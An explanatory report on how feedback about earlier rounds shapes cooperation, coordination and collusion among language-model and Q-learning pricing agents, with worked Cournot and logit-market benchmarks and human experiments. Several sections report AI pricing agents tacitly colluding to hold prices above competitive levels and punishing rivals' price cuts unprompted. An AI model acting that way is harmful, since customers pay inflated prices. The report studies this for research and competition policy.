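# Language-model agents in repeated games: how what they see shapes cooperation, coordination and collusion

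## Repeated games, feedback and language-model agents

A repeated game models a situation in which the same players face the same decision again and again, and each player can base its next move on what happened in earlier rounds. Social scientists use such games to study long-run cooperation. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on game theorist Robert Aumann's work gives the examples of firms that collude to keep prices high, farmers who share pastures and countries that enter into environmental agreements. Researchers have recently begun to use language models as the players. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text, called the prompt. It becomes an agent when someone acts on its answers, for instance by charging the price it names.

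Two hypothetical online sellers, A and B, offer similar headphones. Every morning, each has a language model set its price, with the instruction to earn as much as possible in the long run. Something close to this is already in use. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative-AI pricing tools. Whoever sets up A's agent must decide what to put in its prompt each morning. The prompt could contain only the day's task, or A's own past prices and profits, or the average market price, or B's complete price record. This choice matters because the agent can respond to a price cut only if its prompt reveals it.

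### The stage game and its repetition

The stage game is the single round the players repeat. In this example, it is one morning's pricing decision. Suppose each seller can charge a high or a low price, and daily profits in dollars are as follows, with A's profit first.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A charges low | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

A earns more by charging the low price, whatever B does. It earns 14 dollars instead of 10 if B charges high, and 6 instead of 2 if B charges low. The same holds for B. Two low prices are therefore the Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. The joint optimum is the set of actions that maximises the players' total payoff. Here it is two high prices, which earn the shops 20 dollars in total. A monopolist who owned both shops would choose them. Yao,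 Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, state both conditions for any number of players. If πᵢ is player i's payoff, the joint optimum maximises the sum of all the πᵢ. At a Nash equilibrium, πᵢ is at least as large as player i could make it with any other action while the other players keep theirs unchanged.

In the repeated game, the sellers care about future profits as well as today's. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a seller puts on tomorrow's profit relative to today's. At δ = 0.9, a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the game continues, for instance if either shop might close.

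Repetition makes threats possible. A player with a trigger strategy cooperates until the other player deviates, and then punishes. In the harshest version, grim trigger, A charges the high price until B cuts once, and the low price forever after. If B keeps its price high, it earns 10 a day, which is worth 10/(1 − δ). If B cuts, it earns 14 today and 6 on every later day, which is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high pays when δ is at least 0.5. A milder punishment requires more patience. If a cut leads to two days of low prices on both sides and then a return to high ones, the threshold rises to about 0.62.

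The threat is credible because the low price is each seller's best reply when the other also charges it. But the threat works only if A finds out about the cut and there is no last day that both sellers know in advance. If there were, both would cut on that day because no punishment could follow. They would then have nothing to lose by cutting the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first.

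The folk theorem generalises the example. If the players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the stage game can produce it and each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile rivals. A seller in the table can always secure 6 a day by charging the low price, so patient sellers can earn 10 each in equilibrium. They can also earn 8 each by taking turns to undercut one another, or 6 each by always charging the low price, since neither would gain by stopping.

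The theorem shows which outcomes are possible but gives no rule for choosing among them. Two patient sellers with the same costs and goals may end up at 10 or at 6, depending on what each expects of the other and how they happened to start. Equilibrium reasoning still has some predictive value for human players. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoff structure as the table above, and found that cooperation is more likely to arise when an equilibrium can support it.

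### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

Players cooperate when each gives up a gain in the current round and all are better off as a result. Two farmers who share a pasture cooperate if each grazes fewer animals than would be best for that farmer alone, so that the grass lasts.

Coordination is a different problem because it need not involve any temptation to cheat. Agents coordinate when they settle on compatible actions in a game with several stable outcomes. One example is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Once both are at the same event, neither wants to leave, but they first have to choose the same one. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested pairs of language models on this game, among others.

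In a market, an outcome is supracompetitive if prices or profits are above their level in the Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Tacit collusion means that firms sustain such an outcome without agreement or communication, because each expects the others to react if it deviates. For example, firms A and B collude tacitly if they never communicate and A keeps its price high because B answered A's last price cut with a week of low prices. If A's agent instead sends B's agent a message proposing that both keep their prices high, and B's agent accepts, the collusion is explicit. In both cases the sellers cooperate and their customers pay higher prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements. It is lenient towards tacit collusion, partly because regulators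 regard it as extremely difficult for human managers to achieve.

### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the same difficulty holds for software by letting pairs of pricing programs compete in a simulated market, with 15 possible prices and a discount factor δ of 0.95. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run value of every price in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each period, the program updated one cell by moving the old estimate a small step towards the profit it had just earned plus δ times the best estimate for the next situation. The programs picked prices at random at first, and did so less often over time.

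The programs consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level. The usual measure, profit gain, is profit above Nash as a share of the gap between Nash profit and joint-optimum profit. It was between 70 and 90 percent across the whole range of learning and experimentation rates. To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. Nobody had instructed the programs to punish price cuts, and they could communicate only through their prices.

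The programs might have charged high prices simply because they had learned badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning programs held back output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory of past actions and could not punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn an optimal strategy. In their own market, programs without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse grid of prices would produce on its own. Impatience also lowered profits. Grim trigger can sustain the monopoly outcome in this market only if δ is above about 0.4, and at δ = 0.35 the profit gain was down to 16 percent, although the decline was gradual and began well above the threshold. High prices alone would not be good evidence of tacit collusion, but the high prices of patient programs with memory are, because profits were lower when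 the programs lacked either memory or patience.

The practical objection to the result is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, their behaviour took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is more than 2,300 years for sellers who reprice once a day. Profits begin to rise long before then, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But much of what a program learns is specific to its partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent before it recovered.

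Language models avoid this obstacle because their developers have already trained them on large datasets, so a firm can use one immediately. Fish and colleagues observed language-model sellers setting supracompetitive prices in runs of only 300 periods.

### What a language model carries from one round to the next

A Q-learning program stores its experience in its table, but a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a text, are fixed in training and do not change during a game. Each call to the model is a separate computation that leaves nothing behind for the next one. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) therefore describes language models as stateless, meaning that the prompt is their only source of information about the game's history.

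An experimenter running a repeated game therefore has to give the models a record of earlier rounds as text. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* describes the basic procedure. The researchers write out the rules in words and send them to two models. After both models answer, the researchers add the choices and scores to a running history, then send the rules and history together as the prompt for the next round. Each game lasts ten rounds. Yao and colleagues keep each agent in an isolated session and have a central coordinator collect all the moves before sending out the results, so that the agents move simultaneously and cannot see each other's reasoning.

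An agent in this loop can still improve from round to round through in-context learning, in which the model adapts to information in its prompt without any further update of its parameters (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*). If A's agent tries the low price on Monday and reads on Tuesday what it earned, it may choose differently on Tuesday. But if someone deletes Monday's line from the prompt, Monday's events cannot affect that choice. This gives experimenters a degree of control that they never have over people. Fish and colleagues, for example, reset a run to an earlier period, replaced all of one agent's notes with a single sentence warning against price wars, and replayed the market from there.

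An agent can also get information about the past from its own notes. In the same experiments, each agent wrote down its plans and insights in every period before setting its price, and the prompt for the next period included them. Commercial agents now commonly have a memory module that serves the same purpose. Notes may record events that the official history leaves out, so an experimenter who wants to hide the past from an agent must withhold its notes as well.

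Even an agent without any history has whatever the model learned in training, whereas a Q-learning program has to discover such things by experiment. Fish and colleagues asked agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and the agents consistently answered yes, although their instructions did not mention this.

### Four feedback regimes

The feedback regime is what an agent sees about earlier rounds before it acts again. To illustrate all four regimes, suppose a third seller, C, enters the headphone market. On day 7, A and B charge the high price and C charges the low one. On day 8, the prompt for A's agent contains the rules, the request for a price and one of the following.

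| Feedback regime | What A's agent sees about day 7 |
|---|---|
| No history | Nothing |
| Own-results feedback | A charged the high price and earned 5 dollars |
| Aggregate history | The same, and two of the three sellers charged the high price |
| Full transparency | The same, and B charged the high price while C charged the low one |

An agent that sees no history treats each round as a one-shot game, so it cannot use a trigger strategy. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) includes such a condition. Fifty agents play a game with network effects, in which taking part is worth more when more agents do so. They decide once, without seeing any earlier outcome. In the comparison conditions, the agents play the game repeatedly and see a short, medium or long history.

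With own-results feedback, A's agent can learn which price tends to be profitable, but it may not be able to distinguish a rival's price cut from a day of low demand for headphones. Aggregate history removes this ambiguity by showing that one competitor charged the low price. It does not show which one, so over a week the agent cannot distinguish a market in which C undercuts every day from one in which B and C take turns. With full transparency, the agent can distinguish the two and adapt its response to a particular rival's record.

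Researchers classify feedback differently, and similar terms can mean different things. Goodyear and colleagues contrast agents that see only their own past actions with agents that see everyone's. But the sample prompt in their paper, for a game in which 18 drivers choose between two routes, gives the number of drivers on each route (13 and 5) without identifying them, which is aggregate history in this report's terms. Park and colleagues distinguish full-information feedback from bandit feedback. An agent with bandit feedback learns only the payoff of the action it took, as under own-results feedback. Full-information feedback adds what every other action would have earned in that round. It differs from full transparency because it need not show who did what.

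The number of players also limits which regimes an experiment can compare, because aggregate history and full transparency differ in content only with three or more players. If A and B are the only sellers, A can work out what B did from a report that one of them charged the high price, because A knows its own price. The same applies when two firms choose quantities. A firm that knows total output can subtract its own to find its rival's. A firm that knows only the market price can first calculate total output if it has the formula linking the two.

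An agent's own results can reveal just as much. In the two-seller table above, a seller that charges the high price and earns 2 dollars can infer that its rival charged the low one. In a two-player game, own-results feedback hides the rival's move only if the agent doesn't know the payoff formula or if profits also depend on chance. Fish and colleagues withhold the demand function from their sellers but show each of them every price, so in their two-seller market actions are fully visible, while the rival's sales and profits stay private.

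## Choosing a game and calculating its benchmarks

In the headphone market, each seller can choose between only two prices and has an incentive to charge the low one. Other stage games reward different behaviour, so an experimenter needs to pick one that fits the question. The experimenter then calculates what the agents would earn if they competed, colluded or ignored each other, because without these benchmarks nobody can tell whether an observed price is high.

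### Which game answers which question

The headphone table is an example of the prisoner's dilemma, which tests whether agents resist a temptation. Each agent has one cooperative and one selfish action, so the experimenter can count how often it cooperates. The game cannot show how far sellers would raise prices if they could choose any price. Economists sometimes accept this limit to keep a model simple. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a theoretical model in which sellers can choose only two prices, the competitive one and a higher collusive one. The payoffs then have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

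The battle of the sexes tests coordination. Suppose two friends each get 10 points for attending their preferred event together, 7 points for attending the other event together, and nothing for an evening apart. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each friend goes to their own preferred event with probability 10/17, and the two meet on only 48 percent of evenings. Agents that meet half the time have therefore coordinated no better than chance. By taking turns between the two events, agents can always meet and earn an average of 8.5 points each per evening.

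In a congestion game, an option gets worse as more agents choose it, so the agents do best when they spread out. If ten shoppers choose between two equally fast checkouts, five at each is an equilibrium. If every shopper flips a coin, they split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Spreading out can be hard for copies of one language model, because ten copies with the same prompt may all pick the same checkout.

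Researchers usually study collusion in Cournot or Bertrand markets. Agents choose from many quantities or prices, so the experimenter can measure how much they collude as well as whether they do. Bertrand competition fits online shops, which post prices, while Cournot competition fits markets such as electricity, where firms decide how much to produce and the total determines the price. Yao and colleagues note that language-model agents are beginning to manage generators and batteries in electricity markets. The Cournot game's benchmarks are also simple enough to calculate by hand.

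### A Cournot market worked in full

In the game that Yao and colleagues use, each agent i chooses a quantity xᵢ and earns xᵢ(b − X), where X is the total quantity and b = 15. If production costs nothing, b − X is the market price, so every extra unit lowers the price for all agents.

To find the Nash equilibrium with two agents, suppose one produces x and its rival produces y. The first agent earns x(15 − x − y). This is largest where its derivative with respect to x, 15 − 2x − y, equals zero, so the best reply is x = (15 − y)/2. In equilibrium each agent plays its best reply to the other. Setting x = y gives 5 units each, a price of 5 and a profit of 25 each.

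At the joint optimum, the agents maximise their total profit, X(15 − X), where X is their combined quantity. The maximum is at X = 7.5, where each agent chooses 3.75 units and earns 28.125, and the price is 7.5. Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum, but it counts only the agents' own payoffs. If the agents are firms with customers, the customers pay 7.5 instead of the Nash equilibrium price of 5.

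At the price-taking outcome, each agent ignores its own effect on the price and keeps increasing output as long as the price is above its cost, which is zero. Total output therefore rises to 15 units, or 7.5 each, and profits fall to zero. This benchmark is useful because agents that compete harder than in the Nash equilibrium produce between 5 and 7.5 units each.

The last benchmark is the profit from cheating. If the rival keeps to 3.75 units, the best reply is to produce (15 − 3.75)/2 = 5.625 units, which earns about 31.64 and reduces the rival's profit to about 21.09.

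### How patient the agents must be

The critical discount factor is the lowest δ at which grim trigger can sustain the joint optimum. Let C be the profit from colluding, D the profit from the best deviation and N the Nash profit. By the same comparison as for the headphone sellers, colluding is at least as good as deviating when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Keppo and colleagues derive the same formula for price-setting firms. For the Cournot game, the formula gives (31.64 − 28.125)/(31.64 − 25), or about 0.53. An agent that deviates gains about 3.52 once and then loses 3.125 in every later round, so it is deterred only if it gives future profits substantial weight.

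The deviation in the formula must be the most profitable one available. If the experimenter allowed only the quantities 3.75 and 5, cheating would earn 31.25 and the threshold would drop to 0.5. A two-action version of a market can therefore make collusion look slightly easier to sustain than it is.

With five agents, the same steps give the following numbers.

| | Two agents: quantity each | Two agents: profit each | Five agents: quantity each | Five agents: profit each |
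|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking outcome | 7.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Joint optimum | 3.75 | 28.125 | 1.5 | 11.25 |
| Best deviation from the joint optimum | 5.625 | 31.64 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

The critical discount factor is now (20.25 − 11.25)/(20.25 − 6.25), or about 0.64. Punishment is harsher than before, since each agent loses 5 per round when play returns to Nash, but the gain from cheating has grown faster. An agent that cheats on four others can triple its output and earn 80 percent more that round, compared with 12.5 percent more when it cheats on a single rival.

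For n agents, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) gives each agent's quantity as b/(n + 1) at the Nash equilibrium and b/(2n) at the joint optimum. The critical discount factor is (n + 1)²/[(n + 1)² + 4n], which is 0.61 for four agents and 0.75 for ten.

Agents can also lower the threshold by colluding less. If two agents aim for 4 units each instead of 3.75, the best deviation earns 30.25, and a discount factor of 0.43 is enough.

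Keppo and colleagues instruct their patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95, far above every threshold calculated here. The threshold therefore would not explain any weakening of collusion among such agents as their number grows. A more likely reason is that five agents find it harder than two to settle on a common price and to notice who deviated from it.

### Profit gain

Profit gain puts an outcome on a scale where Nash is 0 and the joint optimum is 1:

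profit gain = (observed profit − Nash profit)/(joint-optimum profit − Nash profit).

If both Cournot agents choose 4 units, each earns 4 × (15 − 8) = 28. The profit gain is (28 − 25)/(28.125 − 25), or 96 percent, although the agents have covered only 80 percent of the distance from 5 units to 3.75. At 4.5 units each, they have covered 40 percent of the distance and have 64 percent of the gain. Profit is nearly flat around its maximum, so the last cuts in output add very little profit. A profit gain of 96 percent therefore doesn't prove that the agents found the joint optimum.

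Profit gain also does not show whether the agents are producing more or less than the amount that maximizes their joint profit. At 3 units each, they produce too little, and their profit gain is again 64 percent, but customers pay 9 per unit instead of 6. Experimenters should therefore report prices or quantities alongside profit gain.

Averages need similar care because profit gain can be negative. In this game, it is −800 percent at the price-taking outcome. If two agents spend nine rounds at the joint optimum and one at the price-taking outcome, their average profit gain is only 10 percent. A reader who saw only this average would mistake them for ordinary competitors.

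### What a known last round does

Suppose both Cournot agents know the game ends after round 10. As with the headphone sellers, cooperation then unravels from the last round back to the first, and both agents choose 5 units in every round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It predicts a profit of 250 for each agent over the ten rounds, although each would have earned 281.25 if both had chosen 3.75 units throughout.

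The argument depends on the stage game having a single Nash equilibrium, as the Cournot game and the prisoner's dilemma do. In a game with several, such as the battle of the sexes, players can choose the last round's equilibrium based on earlier behaviour, so threats can again influence play.

Cooperation therefore means something different when agents know which round is last. Yao and colleagues told their agents that there would be ten rounds, and the agents cooperated for most of them, drifting towards their best replies only in the last two. Fully rational, selfish agents would not have done this, so the threat of punishment cannot be the whole explanation. The agents may have valued fairness, as Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning, or they may have looked only a round or two ahead.

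An experimenter who wants to test the theory of tacit collusion should hide which round is last or make the ending random. If the game has a fixed chance of continuing after each round, the critical value of 0.53 corresponds to an average length of just over two rounds. Leaving out all information about the length is riskier. When Yao and colleagues did so, their agents switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.

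### Price competition with logit demand

Most studies of algorithmic pricing use the market that Calvano and colleagues used for their Q-learning programs, and Fish and colleagues adopted it for language models. The sellers offer similar but not identical products, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers and keeps the rest. With two sellers, the share of potential customers who buy from seller i is

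qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)].

Economists call this logit demand. Here a is the quality of the products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products are. When μ is small, customers readily switch to the cheaper product. The standard values are a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, with a cost of 1 per unit.

For these values, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, give a Nash price of about 1.473 and a joint-optimum price of about 1.925. Both follow from one rule. A higher price earns more per customer but drives some customers away, and the two effects balance when

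price − cost = μ/(1 − s),

where s is the share of customers that the price-setter serves. At Nash, each seller serves about 47 percent and counts only those, so its margin is 0.25/0.53, or 0.47. A monopolist who owned both products would serve 73 percent at the joint optimum. Its margin would be 0.25/0.27, or about 0.925, because it would no longer worry about customers who switch from one of its products to the other.

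Each seller earns a profit of 0.223 per potential customer at Nash and 0.337 at the joint optimum. The best deviation from 1.925 is a price of about 1.66, which earns 0.412. The formula then gives a critical discount factor of about 0.4.

The same price can give very different percentages depending on the measure. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), trained pricing programs ended at an average price of 1.646, which is 12 percent above the Nash price and 38 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. If both sellers charge it, the profit gain is about 57 percent. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which measure each one uses. For instance, Bichler and colleagues use Δ for the distance in prices, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses it for the distance in profits.

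The profit version can turn negative when prices are very high, because too many customers then buy nothing. With two sellers, this happens above a price of about 2.35, roughly 60 percent higher than the Nash price.

### When the products are identical

In the homogeneous Bertrand market, the products are identical and all customers buy from the cheapest seller, or split equally between sellers tied for the lowest price. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works through a case with two sellers, no costs and a total demand of 1 − p. The monopoly price is 0.5, at which each seller earns 0.125. But a seller that charges 0.499 takes the whole market and nearly doubles its profit. Its rival then has the same incentive to undercut 0.499, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches zero. The Nash price therefore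 equals marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), so the Nash equilibrium is the same as the price-taking outcome.

In this market any lasting profit is supracompetitive, whereas a seller in the logit market with a cost of 1 can charge 1.40 and still be below the Nash price. One of n colluding sellers in this market can increase its profit almost n-fold by undercutting the others, so the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n. It is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five, compared with 0.64 for five agents in the Cournot game.

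The homogeneous market is therefore the harder test for collusion, and high prices there are more striking. The logit market is closer to ordinary retail, where customers prefer some brands to others. Using both, as Bichler and colleagues do, lets an experimenter check whether a result depends on how strong the competition is.

### Common errors

The most basic error is to use the wrong benchmark. Any change to the market, including the number of sellers, changes the benchmarks. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the logit market with four sellers has a Nash price of 1.33 and a joint-optimum price of 2.05. Four sellers who all charge 1.40 are therefore pricing above Nash, but they would seem to be pricing below it if compared with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47.

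Keppo and colleagues make this mistake when they express prices in markets with three, four and five sellers relative to 1.47. Their four-seller price of 1.63 is 11 percent above that number but about 23 percent above the correct benchmark. For five sellers, the Nash price is about 1.31, so the reported elevation of 3 percent becomes about 15 percent. That no longer looks like competition, though it is still below the 22 percent they found for two sellers.

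The benchmarks also depend on costs and units. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* uses the usual quality and price sensitivity but sets the cost to zero, so the usual benchmarks of 1.473 and 1.925 do not apply. Fish and colleagues multiply all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, because a language model might react to the size of the numbers, and they have to rescale the benchmarks to match.

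Recalculating the benchmarks by computer for every version of a market is safest. A program can start from any price or quantity, replace it with the best reply, and repeat until it stops changing. In the two-agent Cournot game, starting at 3.75 units gives 5.625, then 4.69, then 5.16, approaching 5. With three or more Cournot agents, the program should update one agent at a time, because if all agents reply at once, their quantities can swing back and forth without settling.

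A coarse grid of allowed prices can create equilibria that the original market doesn't have. Bichler and colleagues use a homogeneous market with a cost of 0.10, a highest price of 0.36 and 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart. Two sellers who both charge 0.126, two steps above cost, split 1,000 customers and earn 13 each. A seller that undercuts by one step serves all 1,000 at half the margin and still earns 13, so 0.126 is a Nash price, as are 0.113 and 0.100. Bichler and colleagues therefore treat all three as competitive.

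The effect is small on their fine grid. But with only four evenly spaced prices between 0.10 and 0.36, a price two steps above cost would be about 0.27, two-thirds of the way from cost to the monopoly price. Sellers could charge it in equilibrium without colluding. The Cournot game has a similar problem if agents can only choose whole units. Then 4 and 6 is an equilibrium as well as 5 and 5, so an agent that produces 4 units may look cooperative when it is only playing a best reply.

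*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) takes its benchmarks from the market with continuous prices, although its agents choose prices from a grid. This practice is common, and it is reasonable if neighbouring prices on the grid are close together. Otherwise the experimenter should find every equilibrium on the grid.

A price ceiling can make results hard to interpret if the agents know about it, because they may use it as an anchor. In the homogeneous market of Bichler and colleagues, the ceiling of 0.36 is the most that customers will pay, so it is also the monopoly price. Several of their language-model agents settled on exactly this price. They may have discovered that it was the most profitable or just picked the highest price allowed, and the price alone is not enough to tell which. Pure anchoring is less plausible because the same type of agent also ended up near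 the joint-optimum price in the logit market, where sellers can charge more than the joint optimum.

Fish and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the ceiling well above the benchmark. They told the agents a ceiling of 2.34 times the monopoly price, a multiplier drawn at random between 1.5 and 2.5. In the standard market this is about 4.50, far above any price a seller would sensibly charge, so an agent that settles near 1.93 cannot have copied that number from its prompt.

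## What more information should do, by theory and by human experiments

In the Cournot market with b = 15, two agents can end up anywhere between the joint optimum of 3.75 units each and the price-taking outcome of 7.5 units each. Economists disagree about which of these outcomes extra information about rivals moves agents toward, and so do competition authorities. *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000) reports that the European Commission accepts the publication of aggregate industry data but regards data on individual firms as anti-competitive. Denmark's Competition Council took the opposite view and published individual concrete producers' prices in October 1993. Prices then rose by 15 to 20 percent.

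### Why transparency should help collusion

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to collusion. Firms cannot punish a cut they cannot see, so the cartel eventually breaks down. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter studied firms with partial information about their rivals. The firms choose quantities and see the market price, but demand varies at random, so the price does not fully reveal what rivals produced. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) describes this setting and uses it for an experiment with pricing programs.

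Suppose demand in the b = 15 market varies around its usual level. A firm produces 3.75 units, expects its rival to do the same, and so expects a price of about 7.5, but one day the price is 5.6. The firm cannot tell whether its rival cheated by raising output to 5.625 or demand was weak that day.

If the firm ignored low prices, its rival could cheat in every round and gain 3.52 each time. The firms therefore need a rule, for instance that whenever the price falls below a threshold, both produce the Nash quantity of 5 units for a fixed number of rounds. If this price war is long enough, neither firm cheats. But weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the threshold and starts a price war even though neither firm has cheated. Both firms can work out that this has happened, but they have to go through with the price war anyway, because if they forgave low prices, cheating would go unpunished.

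The length of the war depends on how noisy the price is. Let p be the chance of a low price when both firms keep to 3.75 units, and q the chance when one of them cheats. As before, C is the profit from colluding, D the profit from the best deviation and δ the discount factor. V is the value of all future profits if the firms go on colluding next round, and W their value if a war starts instead. Cheating does not pay if

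D − C ≤ δ(q − p)(V − W).

The left side is the immediate gain of 3.52. The right side is the extra risk of a war multiplied by its cost. If p is 10 percent, q is 60 percent and δ is 0.95, the right side is 3.33 for a three-round war and 4.07 for a four-round war, so the firms need a war of four rounds. On average they collude for ten rounds and then fight for four. Their average profit is about 27.2 instead of 28.125, a profit gain of 71 percent. If they could see each other's output, the threat of a two-round war would be enough, and they would never have to carry it out.

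The scheme fails when there is more noise. If weak demand caused a low price in 30 percent of rounds, no price war would be long enough to deter cheating at the joint optimum, however patient the firms were. They would have to aim for a higher output, where cheating gains less. The example also understates the firms' difficulty because it considers only one size of cheat, and smaller cheats are harder to detect.

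Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed the theory further in 1986. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, players' ability to detect and punish deviations depends critically on the information they have. In Keppo and colleagues' own two-seller model, a seller with poor market data cannot reliably detect a price cut. Its threats are therefore less credible, and both sellers must be more patient to collude.

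But extra information helps only if it reveals something new. If demand is constant and the firms know the demand formula, total output already shows that somebody has deviated. Retaliation in a Cournot market lowers the price for everyone, so the firms do not need to know who deviated. By the monitoring argument, full transparency should therefore help a lot when demand is noisy, but little more than aggregate history when demand is constant.

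### Why transparency might destroy collusion

Fernando Vega-Redondo reached the opposite conclusion in 1997 by assuming that firms copy whichever firm earned the most in the previous round. Suppose two firms in the b = 15 market are at the Nash equilibrium, where each produces 5 units and earns 25. One of them then produces 6, by mistake or as an experiment. The price falls from 5 to 4, which reduces the larger firm's profit by 1, to 24, and its rival's by 5, to 20. The rival sees that the larger firm earned more and also produces 6, after which both earn 18.

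If one firm now tries 7 units, it earns 14 against its rival's 12, and the rival copies it again. The process ends at 7.5 units each, where margins are zero. A firm that tried 8 units from there would push the price below cost and lose more than its rival, so the rival would not copy it.

Restraint cannot spread in the same way. If two firms each produce 5 units and one cuts its output to 4, it earns 24 while its rival earns 30, so an imitator copies the rival. All firms receive the same price and have the same cost, so the firm with the largest output earns the most whenever the price is above cost. Vega-Redondo proved that, in the long run, firms that copy the best performer and make rare random mistakes spend almost all their time at the price-taking outcome.

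An imitator needs to see each rival's output and profit, which full transparency provides, but does not need to know anything about demand. With three or more firms, aggregate history doesn't show which output did best, so the agent can at most copy the average.

Vega-Redondo's firms imitate without checking how well imitation works for them. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) lets firms switch between imitation and best replies, depending on which has earned more on average. If firms make mistakes about rules less often than about quantities, the market can settle in the long run at either the price-taking outcome or the Nash equilibrium. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, a range of quantities becomes possible. With two firms the range starts at the Nash quantity, but with more than two it can include the joint optimum.

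### Experiments with people

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, tested these ideas on 120 participants in Berlin under five conditions. Groups of four chose quantities for 40 rounds, a length they knew in advance, and the experimenters paid them according to their profits. The price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1, so total output is 49.5 at the joint optimum, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the price-taking outcome.

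| What participants knew about the market | What they saw after each round | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Own profit, price and the others' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | The same, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing | Own profit | 93.6 |
| Nothing | Own profit, and each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |
| Only that conditions were constant and the same for all, and that more output lowers the price | Own profit, and each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |

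The first two rows compare aggregate history with full transparency. When participants could see individual rivals, the margin between price and cost fell from about 16 to about 7. Output also rose when participants who knew nothing about the market saw their rivals' results. That comparison deserves less weight because participants in the fourth row lost money in almost every round, and the experimenters suspected that some had not understood the situation.

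No group colluded. A few participants tried to start cooperation by producing about 12 units, but gave up after the others exploited them. Under full transparency, two-thirds of the participants moved at least partly towards their best reply, while a minority simply copied the most profitable firm. Huck and colleagues think this minority may explain the higher output.

The third row bears on another prediction about own-results feedback. A firm that sees only its own profit can still use trial and error, changing output in the same direction as before if the last change raised profit and reversing otherwise. If all firms happen to cut output at once, all their profits rise, so they all keep cutting. This would produce high prices without any threat of punishment. In simulations, four firms that followed this rule ended at about 14.35 units each, close to the joint optimum of 12.4. But the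 human participants averaged over 23 units each, well above the Nash quantity of 19.8.

In the 2000 experiment, 96 participants sold differentiated products, with some groups setting quantities and others setting prices. Everyone knew how the market worked and had a calculator that worked out best replies. When participants who chose quantities saw only their rivals' average, they produced 74.7 units each, almost exactly the Nash quantity of 74.5. When they also saw each rival's output and profit, they produced 83.4, which is between the Nash quantity and the 89.4 that imitation predicts. Every group with the extra information produced more than any group without it.

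The effect was much weaker in price competition. The average price fell from 45.2 to 41.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Huck and colleagues suggest that a seller thinking of copying a lower price can see at once that it will earn less per unit, whereas a firm that raises its output may overlook the effect on the price. Evidence from Cournot markets may therefore lead us to overestimate how much agents that set prices will imitate each other.

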